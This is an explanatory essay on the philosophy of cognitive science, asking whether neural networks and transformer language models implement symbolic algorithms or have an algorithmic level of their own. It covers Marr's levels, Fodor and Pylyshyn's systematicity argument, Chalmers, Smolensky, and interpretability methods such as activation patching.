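# Whether neural networks implement symbolic algorithms or have an algorithmic level of their own

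## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple numerical units, joined by connections whose strengths come from training on examples. Since the 1980s, cognitive scientists and philosophers have disagreed about how to describe what such a network does with problems that people normally treat with symbols, such as arithmetic or grammar. Some hold that the network is only the machinery on which a symbolic program runs, while others hold that the true account of its procedure has to use the network's own numerical terms. The dispute began over models of the human mind and now extends to large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots. Researchers can record and alter the internal states of many of these models while they run.

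Two computers with different chips can run the same program for adding numbers column by column. We explain how both get 85 from 47 + 38 by describing how the program handles digits and carries, without mentioning the transistors that do the physical work. Now suppose an engineer trains a neural network on examples of addition until it also answers 85. Its units and connections may implement a program of this kind, as the transistors do, and then we can explain how it adds without mentioning them. Or the network may contain no such program, and the explanation must describe the numerical patterns in the network itself.

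### Three levels of description

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a system that processes information must be described at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and why it is the right problem. The algorithmic level concerns the representations the system uses and the steps it performs on them. The implementation level concerns the parts that carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to language models.

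Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it maps a pair of numbers, such as 3 and 4, to their sum. Addition is the right operation because it matches what shoppers expect of a bill. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper sorts them into two piles and pays for each separately, and returning an item should cancel its price. These facts hold whatever numerals the machine uses.

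At the algorithmic level, one has to choose numerals and a procedure. In decimal, one can add 47 and 38 by adding 7 and 8 to get 15, writing 5 and carrying 1, then adding 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which gives 85. In binary, the same carrying procedure turns 101111 and 100110 into 1010101. A different algorithm starts at 47 and counts up 38 times. All three give the same sums, but they differ in ways an observer can detect. Counting takes longer as the second number grows, while column addition takes longer only as the number of digits grows. In decimal column addition, forgetting the carry from the units column leaves the answer wrong by exactly ten. Ku and colleagues list such reaction times and error patterns among the evidence psychologists use to infer algorithms.

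At the implementation level, the same column procedure can be carried out by gears, transistors or a child with a pencil. The levels constrain one another only loosely, since many algorithms can solve the same problem and many machines can run the same algorithm.

What counts as implementation also depends on which system one is describing. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) uses the example of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route that visits every city once. A program can solve it at the algorithmic level by heuristic search, a symbolic procedure that uses rules of thumb to explore possible routes, while a neural network supplies those rules at the level below. Such a program is symbolic at the algorithmic level but not at the one below. One can also describe the network by itself at all three levels.

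For a trained network, the middle level is the hardest to describe. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that without a way to interpret the network, one can only call its lists of numbers the representations and its whole computation from input to output the algorithm. That description is trivially true of any network and doesn't explain what the numbers represent.

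### Classical symbol systems

Whether a neural network runs a symbolic program depends on what makes a program symbolic. A widely used definition comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural-network models of the mind. They define a classical symbol system by two features.

In a system with combinatorial structure, some representations are atomic and others are complex. A complex representation has constituents that are themselves representations, and its meaning depends on what they mean and how they are arranged. For example, "John" is a constituent of the representation of "John loves Mary".

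The other mark is that operations respond to this structure. For example, a reasoning system might have an operation that takes any expression of the form P&Q ("P and Q") and produces P. The same operation turns "A&B" into "A" and "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)" into "(A or B or C)", because it depends only on the form of the expression.

Fodor and Pylyshyn make the definition more precise by comparing two imaginary machines that make the same inference. The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there, it writes P. The expression "A&B" on its tape literally contains an "A". The other machine is a small network in which a node labeled "A&B" is connected to a node labeled "A", so exciting the first excites the second. Neither node is part of the other. The labels are notes for human readers, so swapping them would not affect how the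 network runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape changes what the classical machine does.

The definition therefore requires that the structure exist physically in the system and cause its behaviour. But a classical system need not store its rules as explicit statements, and it may carry out many operations at once, so the fact that networks work in parallel does not settle whether they are classical.

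### Neural networks and distributed representations

Each unit in a network holds a number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each incoming activation by the strength, or weight, of its connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function replaces negative sums with zero. With incoming activations of 1.0 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the sum is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the unit's activation is 0.5. If the second input rises to 2.0, the sum falls to −0.4 and the activation is 0. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

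A neural network's weights are set by training, not by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the usual method, which starts from random weights, compares the network's output on each example with the desired output, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network may also give good answers on examples outside the training set. This procedure specifies what the network should output, but not what algorithm it should use.

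It also leaves open what individual units stand for. In a local representation, the simplest arrangement, each item has its own unit. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a distributed representation as one in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many items. One of the paper's examples, with numbers added here for illustration, uses apes. Four units represent them, with the pattern [1, 1, 0, 1] for chimpanzees and [1, 1, 1, 0] for gorillas. To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, the network raises the weight from each active unit to a "likes onions" unit from 0 to 0.3. The chimpanzee pattern now produces 0.9 at that unit. The gorilla pattern produces 0.6 because it shares two active units with the chimpanzee pattern, although the network has received no information about gorillas and onions.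 With a local code such as [1, 0, 0, 0] for chimpanzees and [0, 1, 0, 0] for gorillas, the gorilla pattern would still produce 0.

Networks often develop distributed codes through training alone. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, distinguished vowels from consonants by two characteristic patterns of activity across all its intermediate units, rather than by a separate unit for each.

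A distributed pattern has parts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn stress that these are constituents only if they are themselves representations with a meaning, and spreading an item over a thousand units does not guarantee that. Adding patterns together also fails to preserve the order of the items. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with patterns of two numbers. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], their sum, [2.6, 1.5], can stand for "dogs jump", but the same method gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" a single code. Recording which item fills which position is called binding, and any network that distinguishes the two sentences must do this somehow. Hinton and colleagues suggested separate groups of units for the agent and for the thing acted upon, so that the same animal activates different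 units in the two roles.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that operate on a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model assigns each token a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and then refines that vector through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running vector at each position in the text the residual stream.

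Each layer makes two additions to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the running vector after layer ℓ, Attn is the contribution of the attention heads, MLP is the contribution of the feedforward layer (a multilayer perceptron), and h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention heads have made their addition. Because every component adds its output to the same running vector, the vector at any depth equals the initial one plus the sum of all contributions so far. Researchers can therefore separate one component's contribution from the rest.

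Attention heads move information between positions. From the running vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at the current position against only the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The head then adds a transformed version of the mixture to the running vector at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine how much of each position's value is carried over. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, compare this to memory addressing in a conventional computer, because the content at one position can determine which other position the model retrieves from.

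Feedforward layers apply the same weighted sums and nonlinearity to each position's running vector separately, so they do not move information between positions. Barez and colleagues associate them mainly with transforming information and recalling facts.

After the last layer, the model converts the running vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It selects one token, appends it to the text and runs again.

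### Circuits and interventions

A language model contains too many components to describe all at once, so researchers usually study one behaviour at a time. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network's graph of computations that contributes to a particular behaviour. It consists of components or internal features and the connections that carry information between them. In one well-known example, two attention heads work together to continue a repeated sequence. If the text contains A followed by B and then A again, one part of the circuit matches the second A to the first, and another copies B forward as the prediction.

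Researchers differ on which of Marr's levels a circuit belongs to. Ku and colleagues list circuits under implementation, alongside the study of neural circuits in brains. Davies and Khakzar treat the search for circuits as the search for algorithms. A bare list of a circuit's components fits the implementation level better, while an account of what each component represents and which step it performs fits the algorithmic level better.

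To test a claim about a circuit, researchers intervene on the network during a run. The basic method is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the model predicts "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", for which it predicts "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on both prompts and saves the internal states from the Eiffel Tower run. The experimenter then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the vector at one layer and position with its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts to "Paris", that vector was sufficient to produce the change in this context. In one of their examples, the layer 20 vector from the token "Tower" had this effect. When they converted that vector directly into token scores, "France" came first and "Paris" third, so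 reading a state this way does not fully show how it will affect the output.

The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists what a practical experiment needs: an input that produces the behaviour, a closely matched input that does not, a choice of internal states to copy, and a numerical measure such as the difference between two logits. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Rome" in the Eiffel Tower run and 4 lower in the Colosseum run. A patch that raises the difference in the Colosseum run from −4 to +2 closes 6 of the 8 points between the runs, or 75 per cent.

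Patching can test a hypothesis about which algorithm a network uses, as well as one about location. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds by columns and stores the carry in a particular internal state. The sum 47 + 38 produces a carry, and 41 + 32 does not. Copying the proposed carry state from the run on 47 + 38 into the run on 41 + 32 should then change the second answer from 73 to 83. Any other result would count against the hypothesis.

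*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the chosen state can be a whole layer, an attention head, a single neuron or a direction that cuts across many neurons. The paper focuses on the risk that an intervention will put the network into states unlike those it normally enters. A successful patch also does not rule out other causes of the behaviour, and the state may still be relevant if the patch fails, so *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patches with other tests, including control patches on unrelated states.

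### The positions in dispute

A network's correct answer to an addition problem does not show which position is right, because all of them allow that a network can add. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) stresses that even Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued that thought requires classical symbols, accepted that a network could implement a classical system and behave like one.

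On the implementational view, a network that thinks or reasons does so by implementing a classical symbol system, and the network is the machinery that system runs on. On the subsymbolic view, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed, the exact account of the processing is about distributed numerical patterns, and symbolic rules approximate it. On the eliminative view, symbols can be useful summaries but have no place in the true account of the processing. For the network that answers 85, digits and carries would be working parts of its procedure on the first view, an approximate description of that procedure on the second, and only an observer's shorthand on the third.

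Griffiths and colleagues defend a fourth option, in which symbolic systems such as arithmetic and grammar describe the task but not the processing. On this view, symbolic systems belong at Marr's computational level, and subsymbolic processes occupy the algorithmic level.

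## The case that networks implement symbol systems

The main argument for the implementational view comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper and concerns the human mind. They argue that only representations with constituents can explain two features of thought, productivity and systematicity. A network model of thought therefore does not explain these features if its representations lack constituents. If the representations do have constituents, and the network's operations respond to them, the network implements a classical symbol system.

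### Productivity and systematicity

Thought is productive if there is no limit in principle to the number of thoughts a person can have. Nobody has more than a finite number, but Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute this to limited time and memory, noting that people often handle language better with pencil and paper. A finite mind can have an unlimited range of thoughts if it builds complex representations from a finite stock of parts and can use those representations as parts of larger ones. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Lengthening the tape adds memory without changing the program, whereas adding units to a network alters its connections and so changes the computation.

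Many network researchers rejected the premise that people can think an unlimited number of thoughts. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led much of the work on networks in the 1980s, noted that people struggle to understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and doubted that unlimited nesting is essential to human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that other nested phrases are easy to understand, such as "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". But their main argument was based on systematicity, which doesn't depend on the premise.

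A mind is systematic if its ability to think some thoughts brings with it the ability to think certain others. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from a phrase book, where a traveller can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker has this gap. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind made up of such unrelated abilities "punctate" and hold that there are none. They were prepared to bet that animal minds are not punctate either, because it would be strange to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

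Inference is systematic too. People who infer P from "P and Q and R" also infer P from "P and Q". The parts of a thought also have to keep their meaning from one thought to the next. The inference from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" to "turtles are slower than Ferraris" is valid only if "slower than" stands for the same relation each time.

### From constituents to the dilemma

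Constituents explain all this simply. If the thoughts about John and the girl consist of the same three parts, and the mind can put either person in either position, then a mind that can think one can also think the other. If "P and Q and R" and "P and Q" have the same form, a single operation can extract P from both.

The networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn attack represent each thought with a node, either one unit or a group of units. No node is part of another, so a network can have a node for "John loves the girl" without having one for "the girl loves John". A designer could always include both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that this merely stipulates systematicity. They argue that a theory of mind has to provide a mechanism that makes minds systematic, and the only one they knew of was classical.

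They also considered a solution that resembles Hinton and colleagues' separate units for the agent and the thing acted upon. "John loves Mary" becomes a set of three active features: John-as-agent, loves, and Mary-as-patient. This works for one fact at a time, but "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same six features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary." More specific features, such as John-as-agent-of-loving-Mary, would distinguish the two, but the network would then need about as many features as the language has sentences. Giving the features internal parts would avoid needing so many, but it would also turn them into classical symbols.

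The other half of the dilemma concerns networks that do have constituents. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that such networks are possible, since one can build a Turing machine out of network units. They place such a network at the level of machinery because they define the cognitive level as the level at which a system's states represent things, and cognitive architecture as the basic operations on those states. If the operations that explain thought act on structured symbols, then a theory of thought is a theory of those operations. The units and weights explain how a particular device carries them out, and another device could carry them out differently without changing the theory.

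Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest testing whether a claim concerns machinery by asking if it also holds of the VAX, a conventional computer of the time, at its lowest level. A VAX is electrically active almost everywhere at once, and its elements switch when their input passes a threshold, much as units in a network do. Yet it runs programs that manipulate symbols one step at a time, so parallel activity in a brain or a network is not evidence against a symbolic program. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that if networks only implement cognition, they may constrain psychology no more than biochemistry does.

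### What a systematic mind needs explained

A network could still behave systematically, and one that implements a classical system would. The question is why minds are systematic at all. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas explain the difference with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb.

A mind that stored a complete list of the four sentences aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb would show perfectly systematic behaviour. But a list can hold any of the sixteen subsets of these sentences, so if every speaker has all four, storing lists does not explain why. A symbolic grammar needs one rule: if t and t′ are terms, then tRt′ is a sentence. A speaker who has this rule and both terms has all four sentences, and so cannot have aRb without bRa.

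Goodale and Mascarenhas allow that a mind might physically store the four sentences as a list, which may be the most efficient method for such a small language. This fits badly with Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that symbolic structure exist physically and cause behaviour. If the mind only looks up a list, the grammar describes what it knows but is not the procedure it follows. The explanation would then have to include whatever made the list complete, such as learning or evolution.

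The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa raised a different difficulty in *Explaining Systematicity* (1997) and later in *The Systematicity Arguments* (2003). A classical system can have constituents, and operations that respond to them, and still be punctate. For example, if its grammar allows only a before the R and only b after it, the system can generate only aRb, not bRa. To rule this out, the classicist has to assume that minds have a particular grammar, just as the network theorist has to assume that they have a particular set of nodes. Stipulating systematicity is therefore no more adequate for the classicist than for the network theorist.

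Classicists answer that symbolic systems are systematic "by default". Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can contrive a punctate grammar, but its definition has to sort the terms into separate classes. This makes it more complex than the unrestricted grammar, and the extra complexity needs a reason. Networks have no such default, because they can represent a whole sentence without representing its words.

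This answer meets a weaker demand than the one Fodor and Pylyshyn made. They asked for a mechanism that ensures systematicity, and a default ensures it only if something makes minds favour simple grammars. Steven Phillips and William Wilson were dissatisfied with the answer and looked for a more exact version in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them. They wanted to identify which symbolic theories must be systematic. The weaker standard also helps Fodor and Pylyshyn's opponents, because a network would be systematic by default if its design made the systematic solution the easiest one. Smolensky's tensor products, which the next section explains, are an attempt at such a design.

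### Rules over variables

In 1988, the year of Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince published *On Language and Connectionism*, which distinguishes kinds of connectionism, the modelling of minds with networks. In implementational connectionism, networks carry out the operations of an existing symbolic theory. In eliminative connectionism, they replace symbolic theories altogether. In "revisionist" connectionism, networks still process symbols, but trying to build them forces researchers to change the symbolic theory. A discovery about networks could then change psychological theory without removing symbols from it.

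Pinker and Prince's main target was an eliminative model, Rumelhart and McClelland's network that learned to turn the sound of an English verb's stem into the sound of its past tense without any stored rule. They pointed out that "ring" and "wring" sound the same but become "rang" and "wrung", so a network that receives only the sound cannot get both right. The model also got some unfamiliar verbs badly wrong, producing "membled" as the past tense of "mail". A rule such as "add -ed to the stem" avoids such errors because "stem" is a variable that can stand for any verb, including one that resembles no verb the speaker has heard.

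The psychologist Gary Marcus made variables central to the argument, notably in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). In one demonstration, a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers from training examples that all end in 0, such as 1010, 0100 and 1110. When given 1111, people who have seen the same examples answer 1111, but the network answers 1110. The usual training method changes each weight in proportion to the activation that passes through it. The last input unit is always at 0 during training, so the weights leading from it never change, and the last output unit learns to stay at 0. The other output units learn to copy, but each output unit has its own weights, so what the others learn does not carry over to the last one.

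Marcus concluded that the mind contains operations over variables, which treat every value of a variable alike. He asked which neural networks have such operations, rather than rejecting networks. He held that any network that has them implements symbol manipulation, whether or not its designers describe it that way.

The current version of this view is based on the transformer. An attention head applies the same query, key and value weights at every position, so what it learns at one position is available at the others, which was not true of the copying in Marcus's network. Griffiths and colleagues compare attention to memory addressing without holding the implementational view, but a defender of that view can take the comparison literally. On that reading, the position is a location in memory, the vector there is its current content, and a head that copies the content whatever it is treats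 it as the value of a variable.

The comparison is imperfect because a conventional computer fetches the content of one address, whereas a head that puts 0.9 of its attention on one position and 0.1 on another retrieves a mixture of the two. The key and the value also come from the same vector, so an item's content can affect whether the head finds it. The design makes operations over variables possible, but we need experiments on trained models, described in later sections, to find out whether they use attention in this way.

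### Whether the machinery can be ignored

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accept that networks are a theory of implementation but deny that this makes them irrelevant to psychology. They distinguish two ways the cognitive level might be independent of its implementation. We might be able to specify it without mentioning the hardware, as we can specify a computer program, or the hardware might have no effect on how it behaves. Both sides regard the second possibility as absurd. Fodor and Pylyshyn need the first kind of independence, which Chater and Oaksford doubt the mind has.

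Chater and Oaksford's simplest example concerns speed. Neurons take tens of milliseconds to fire, so a mental process lasting under a second has time for only about a hundred sequential steps. One could add two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from the second and giving it to the first. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million steps, yet most people answer in less than a second, so the hardware rules out this algorithm. Fodor and Pylyshyn had replied to arguments of this kind that classical processes can run in parallel, and that nobody knows whether a neuron's firing is the right unit of time. Chater and Oaksford answer that a limit a hundred times higher would still exclude many algorithms. They are right, but the limit does not exclude symbolic algorithms in general, since column addition of two seven-digit numbers takes only about seven steps.

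A neural network tends to give similar things similar patterns, so damage often makes it retrieve a related item, such as one fruit in place of another. A computer that scatters arbitrary codes across its memory may survive damage too, but its errors will not be related in meaning to the correct items. Fodor and Pylyshyn had also suggested that rules might become active by degrees, with the result depending on how a device implements them. Chater and Oaksford think this gives up the independence of the cognitive level, because predicting which rule will apply then requires knowledge of the hardware.

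The classicist can accept that behaviour depends on the hardware. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that all behaviour results from both symbol manipulation and the medium in which it takes place. The classicist can also include degrees in the symbolic theory, as expert systems do by attaching probabilities to rules. Chater and Oaksford object that the standard calculations with such probabilities soon require too much computation.

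Chater and Oaksford's hardest case for the classicist is everyday reasoning. Someone who sees Fred walk past at nine each morning infers that he is about to buy his newspaper. The inference fails on Christmas Day, if someone is mugging Fred, or if he is already reading the paper. A purely symbolic rule seems to need a clause for every such exception, and the exceptions are endless. A network that has learned about chimpanzees and onions extends the knowledge to gorillas without a rule, and further training can override the result. Chater and Oaksford call this a toy example and describe the network approach as embryonic. Their reply weakens the dilemma without removing it, because a network that only implements a symbol system may still be needed to explain how people reason.

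### Operating on structure without taking it apart

In *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (1990), the philosopher David Chalmers first objects that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument rules out too much. They present it as covering every network, whether its nodes are single units or patterns over many units. But a network that implements a Turing machine is also a network, and everyone agrees that it can have constituents. The argument makes no exception for such implementations, so its conclusion would wrongly apply to them too. Chalmers compares this reasoning to proving that life cannot arise on any planet and then concluding that there is life only on Earth.

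A classicist can reply that Fodor and Pylyshyn are discussing only the cognitive level, and that in an implementation the symbols exist at a higher level than the nodes. Chalmers anticipates this reply and answers that symbols existing only as patterns over many nodes are distributed representations, so exempting them from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument may exempt other networks too.

Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, defends Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion but identifies the gap in their argument more exactly. The argument works if each thought has its own unit or group of units, because one group can exist without another, but not if two thoughts are different patterns over the same units. In that case, a network that can produce the first pattern already has all the units it needs for the second. One would still have to show that the network can produce both, but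 Fodor and Pylyshyn give no reason to think this is impossible.

Chalmers also ran an experiment with a type of network, designed by Jordan Pollack, that compresses three items into one code. Each word has a pattern over 13 units, so three words fill 39 input units. The network passes these inputs through 13 intermediate units and learns to reproduce them at the output. The 13 intermediate activations then serve as a code for the three words together, and the network can take this code as an input when it builds a larger structure. With five choices each for subject, verb and object, Chalmers had 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive counterparts. The network learned to encode and decode all 250.

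Chalmers then trained a second network to turn the code of an active sentence directly into the code of its passive. It learned from 75 pairs, and when he tested it on the other 50 active sentences, all 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence. The reverse operation worked equally well. A classical program would pick out "John", "love" and "Michael" and put them in new positions, but the second network never extracted them, and Chalmers concluded that it was in no sense an implementation of a classical algorithm.

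The encoding network had trained on all 250 sentences, including those in the test, so only the change from active to passive was new. The sentences also had just two forms and a small vocabulary. Even so, the result counts against a claim that Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin made in 1990. They stipulated that a classical constituent must be physically present whenever the whole expression is, and argued that an absent part cannot cause anything. In Chalmers's codes the words are not present as separate parts, but the output still depended on the sentence's structure in the right way.

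The nearest thing to a classicist answer is Lormand's reply to a similar proposal by the philosopher Tim van Gelder. Lormand imagines tiny clerks who write sentences on blackboards and, to save space, store each one as an unstructured abbreviation. They have to expand an abbreviation before they can reason with it, so they still use a language. If they learned instead to go straight from one abbreviation to another, they could no longer apply a general rule, such as "if you want something and it is in a container, find the container", to both coffee in a cup and tools in a shop. They would need separate information for every case. Chalmers's network is an exception, since it handled the 50 new sentences with what it had learned from the other 75. But the new sentences closely resembled the training examples, and Lormand's doubt about wider generalisation remains.

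Chalmers also replies with an argument that does not depend on the experiment. Even if networks handle structured thoughts by implementing a classical system, such thoughts are only one part of the mind, alongside perception, motor control and memory. He remarks that a behaviourist could have argued in the same way that any theory that accounts for conditioning merely implements behaviourism.

### A new kind of language of thought

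A network that responds to structure without containing separate parts may still fit the classical view. Fodor called a classical system of mental representations a language of thought. Aydede, in *Language of Thought* (1997), argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions are enough to define one: its representations have constituent structure, and its operations respond to that structure. How a device meets these conditions, including whether the parts of an expression sit side by side, is a matter of implementation. A network that met both conditions with overlapping patterns would therefore have a language of thought, though a new and possibly very interesting one. Aydede does not claim that any network has done so, and thinks it an open question whether operations can respond to structure that is only implicit.

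Lormand reaches a similar verdict. He thinks the most interesting networks of his time implemented a language of thought, but not one that researchers had already described. On this view, an unfamiliar procedure in a network is not evidence against the classical position, because the procedure may belong to an unfamiliar symbol system.

The danger is that nothing would then count against the classical position. Lormand illustrates this with a drinks machine adapted from the philosopher Martin Davies. A token's shape selects coffee (round) or tea (square), and its colour selects milk (red) or no milk (blue). The machine is systematic because if it can handle "coffee with milk" and "tea without milk", it can also handle the other two combinations. Davies counts a token's shape and colour as its syntactic structure. Lormand objects that if this is enough, almost any systematic device has a language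 of thought, and the hypothesis no longer explains anything. He therefore requires the parts of a symbol to occupy different places or times, as words in a sentence do. Aydede regards this condition as irrelevant.

Lormand doubted that networks could do much without separate parts of this kind. A unit has few properties that can vary at once, perhaps only its activation and threshold, so it could combine at most two ideas. By contrast, if an oboe stood for John, a trumpet for Mary and a drum for loving, all three sounds could fill the same room at once, and the result would be systematic without being a language of thought in his sense. He thought patterns of activation could not combine in this way. But the running vector in a transformer is a sum of many contributions over the same units, so it is more like the sounds in the room than the words in a sentence.

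## The case that networks have an algorithmic level of their own

The argument that networks are only machinery is older than Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper. In 1985, McClelland and Rumelhart published a model of memory in which each experience slightly changes many connections, and each connection holds traces of many experiences. In *A question of levels* (1985), the psychologist Donald Broadbent conceded that memory is probably distributed in this way, but argued that this was a fact about physiology, not psychology.

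### A dispute about levels

Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) write in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* that Broadbent recognised only two of Marr's levels, the computational and the implementational. He assigned psychology to the computational level, so distributed storage had to belong to the implementational level, where psychological evidence was irrelevant. He added that a system with a separate location for each item could compute anything a distributed system can.

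Broadbent also defended a rival theory, John Morton's logogen model of 1969, which gives each word its own detector, or logogen. Seeing a word once makes it easier to recognise later, which the model can explain as a lasting change in the word's logogen. But the benefit seemed to depend on whether people had seen or heard the word, and even on its format, so the model appeared to need several logogens for one word. A distributed model doesn't need extra detectors, because any change in how a word is presented changes the pattern of activity. Broadbent replied that the first exposure might affect the whole pathway leading to a single logogen.

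Rumelhart and McClelland answered that Broadbent had left out the algorithmic level, where most psychological theories belong, including the logogen model. Psychologists measure how long a task takes, which problems are hard and how noise affects performance, and a computational theory covers none of these. Two programs can sort the same list at very different speeds. To sort 1,000 names, one that compares every pair makes about 500,000 comparisons, while one that sorts small groups and merges them makes about 10,000. So showing that two systems can compute the same things does not show that one implements the other.

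A subtler version of Broadbent's objection compares the levels to programming languages. A program called a compiler translates code written in a language such as Pascal into assembly code, which is closer to the machine's own instructions. According to the objection, there is no reason to state a theory of memory in the equivalent of assembly code. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that the two versions match exactly only because a compiler produced one from the other. A program written directly in assembly code may match no Pascal program, and science has no compiler to guarantee a match between its levels.

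The same is true of training, which does not start from a symbolic program. A trained network might still match such a program exactly, if the program is a good solution to the task. Rumelhart and McClelland's argument shows only that we cannot assume the network does.

They preferred a comparison with physics that Smolensky had suggested. Newton's mechanics treats objects as wholes and gives accurate predictions over a wide range, but it is an approximation to quantum theory, and physicists know where it fails. Logogens might be approximations of the same kind. Morton's model must give a word either one logogen or three. In a distributed model, the patterns for the seen word and the heard word can overlap to any degree, so a word can have the equivalent of two and a half logogens.

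### Smolensky's subconceptual level

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) develops this comparison into a general theory. It begins with two ways of performing a task. A physics student who has just learned a law applies it consciously, step by step. An expert often sees the answer without consciously applying any rule, and a fluent speaker handles grammar the same way. In the symbolic models of the time, experts and speakers follow similar rules unconsciously. Smolensky accepts that the student follows rules but rejects this account of the expert. He calls the expert's processing intuitive, and thinks it covers perception, practised movement and most use of language.

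In his account, the state of the intuitive system is a vector with one number for each unit, and an equation determines how the vector changes over time. A simple equation of this kind is

da_i/dt = f(Σ_j w_ij a_j) − a_i

where a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij is the weight of the connection to it from unit j, and f is a nonlinear function. Each activation moves towards the value that the unit's inputs determine. The weights play the part that a program plays in a conventional computer.

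A concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit stands for something finer than a concept. In the past-tense network that Pinker and Prince criticised, the word "go" is a large pattern over features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Speakers do not think about such features when they say "went". One can still describe how the patterns for whole words interact, but Smolensky expects any manageable description to be incomplete, informal or only approximately true, whereas the complete and precise account describes the units.

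Smolensky calls the level of the units subconceptual and places it between concepts and neurons. Like the brain, these models have continuously varying states and store knowledge in changeable connections. But neurons, unlike the models' units, have positions in space and send discrete signals over long distances. Modelers also tend to take the features that the units represent from existing theories of the task, such as linguistic theory, because little is known about how the brain represents language.

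Fodor and Pylyshyn remarked that a theory of this kind still has states that represent things and only divides them more finely. They are right, so the two sides agree that networks have representations but disagree about whether the exact laws of processing apply to representations of concepts or only to the finer features.

A computer's ability to simulate a network does not show that the network implements a symbolic algorithm. When a program simulates the past-tense network, its symbols stand for activations and weights, not for "go" and "went", so they are not the symbols that classicists believe people think with.

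### How rules emerge from soft constraints

Smolensky treats each connection as a soft constraint, one that other constraints can override. A positive connection favours states in which both units are active, and a negative one disfavours them. He calls the degree to which a state satisfies all the constraints together its harmony. For units that are either on (1) or off (0), a simple version is

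H = Σ w_ij a_i a_j

with the sum taken over all pairs of units. The network settles into a state with high harmony.

In one experiment, Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, and calculated a network's weights from the answers. Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network's output included a coffee cup and a coffee pot but no fireplace or computer.

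A smaller example with invented weights shows how this works. Suppose the weight between "oven" and "coffee cup" is 2, between "oven" and "fireplace" −1, and between "sofa" and "fireplace" 2, with all others 0. If the room has an oven, adding a coffee cup gives H = 2, and adding a fireplace as well lowers H to 1, so the network infers only the cup. If the room also has a sofa, adding the fireplace raises H from 2 to 3, so the network infers both. Learning about the sofa reverses the network's earlier conclusion about the fireplace, without any rule that lists exceptions. Chater and Oaksford thought everyday reasoning requires this kind of revision.

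In the room network, the features of a typical bathroom form a state with higher harmony than its neighbours, and the network moves towards that state from similar ones. It behaves as though it had a stored description of bathrooms, although it has no unit for "bathroom" and the description is only a property of the whole set of weights.

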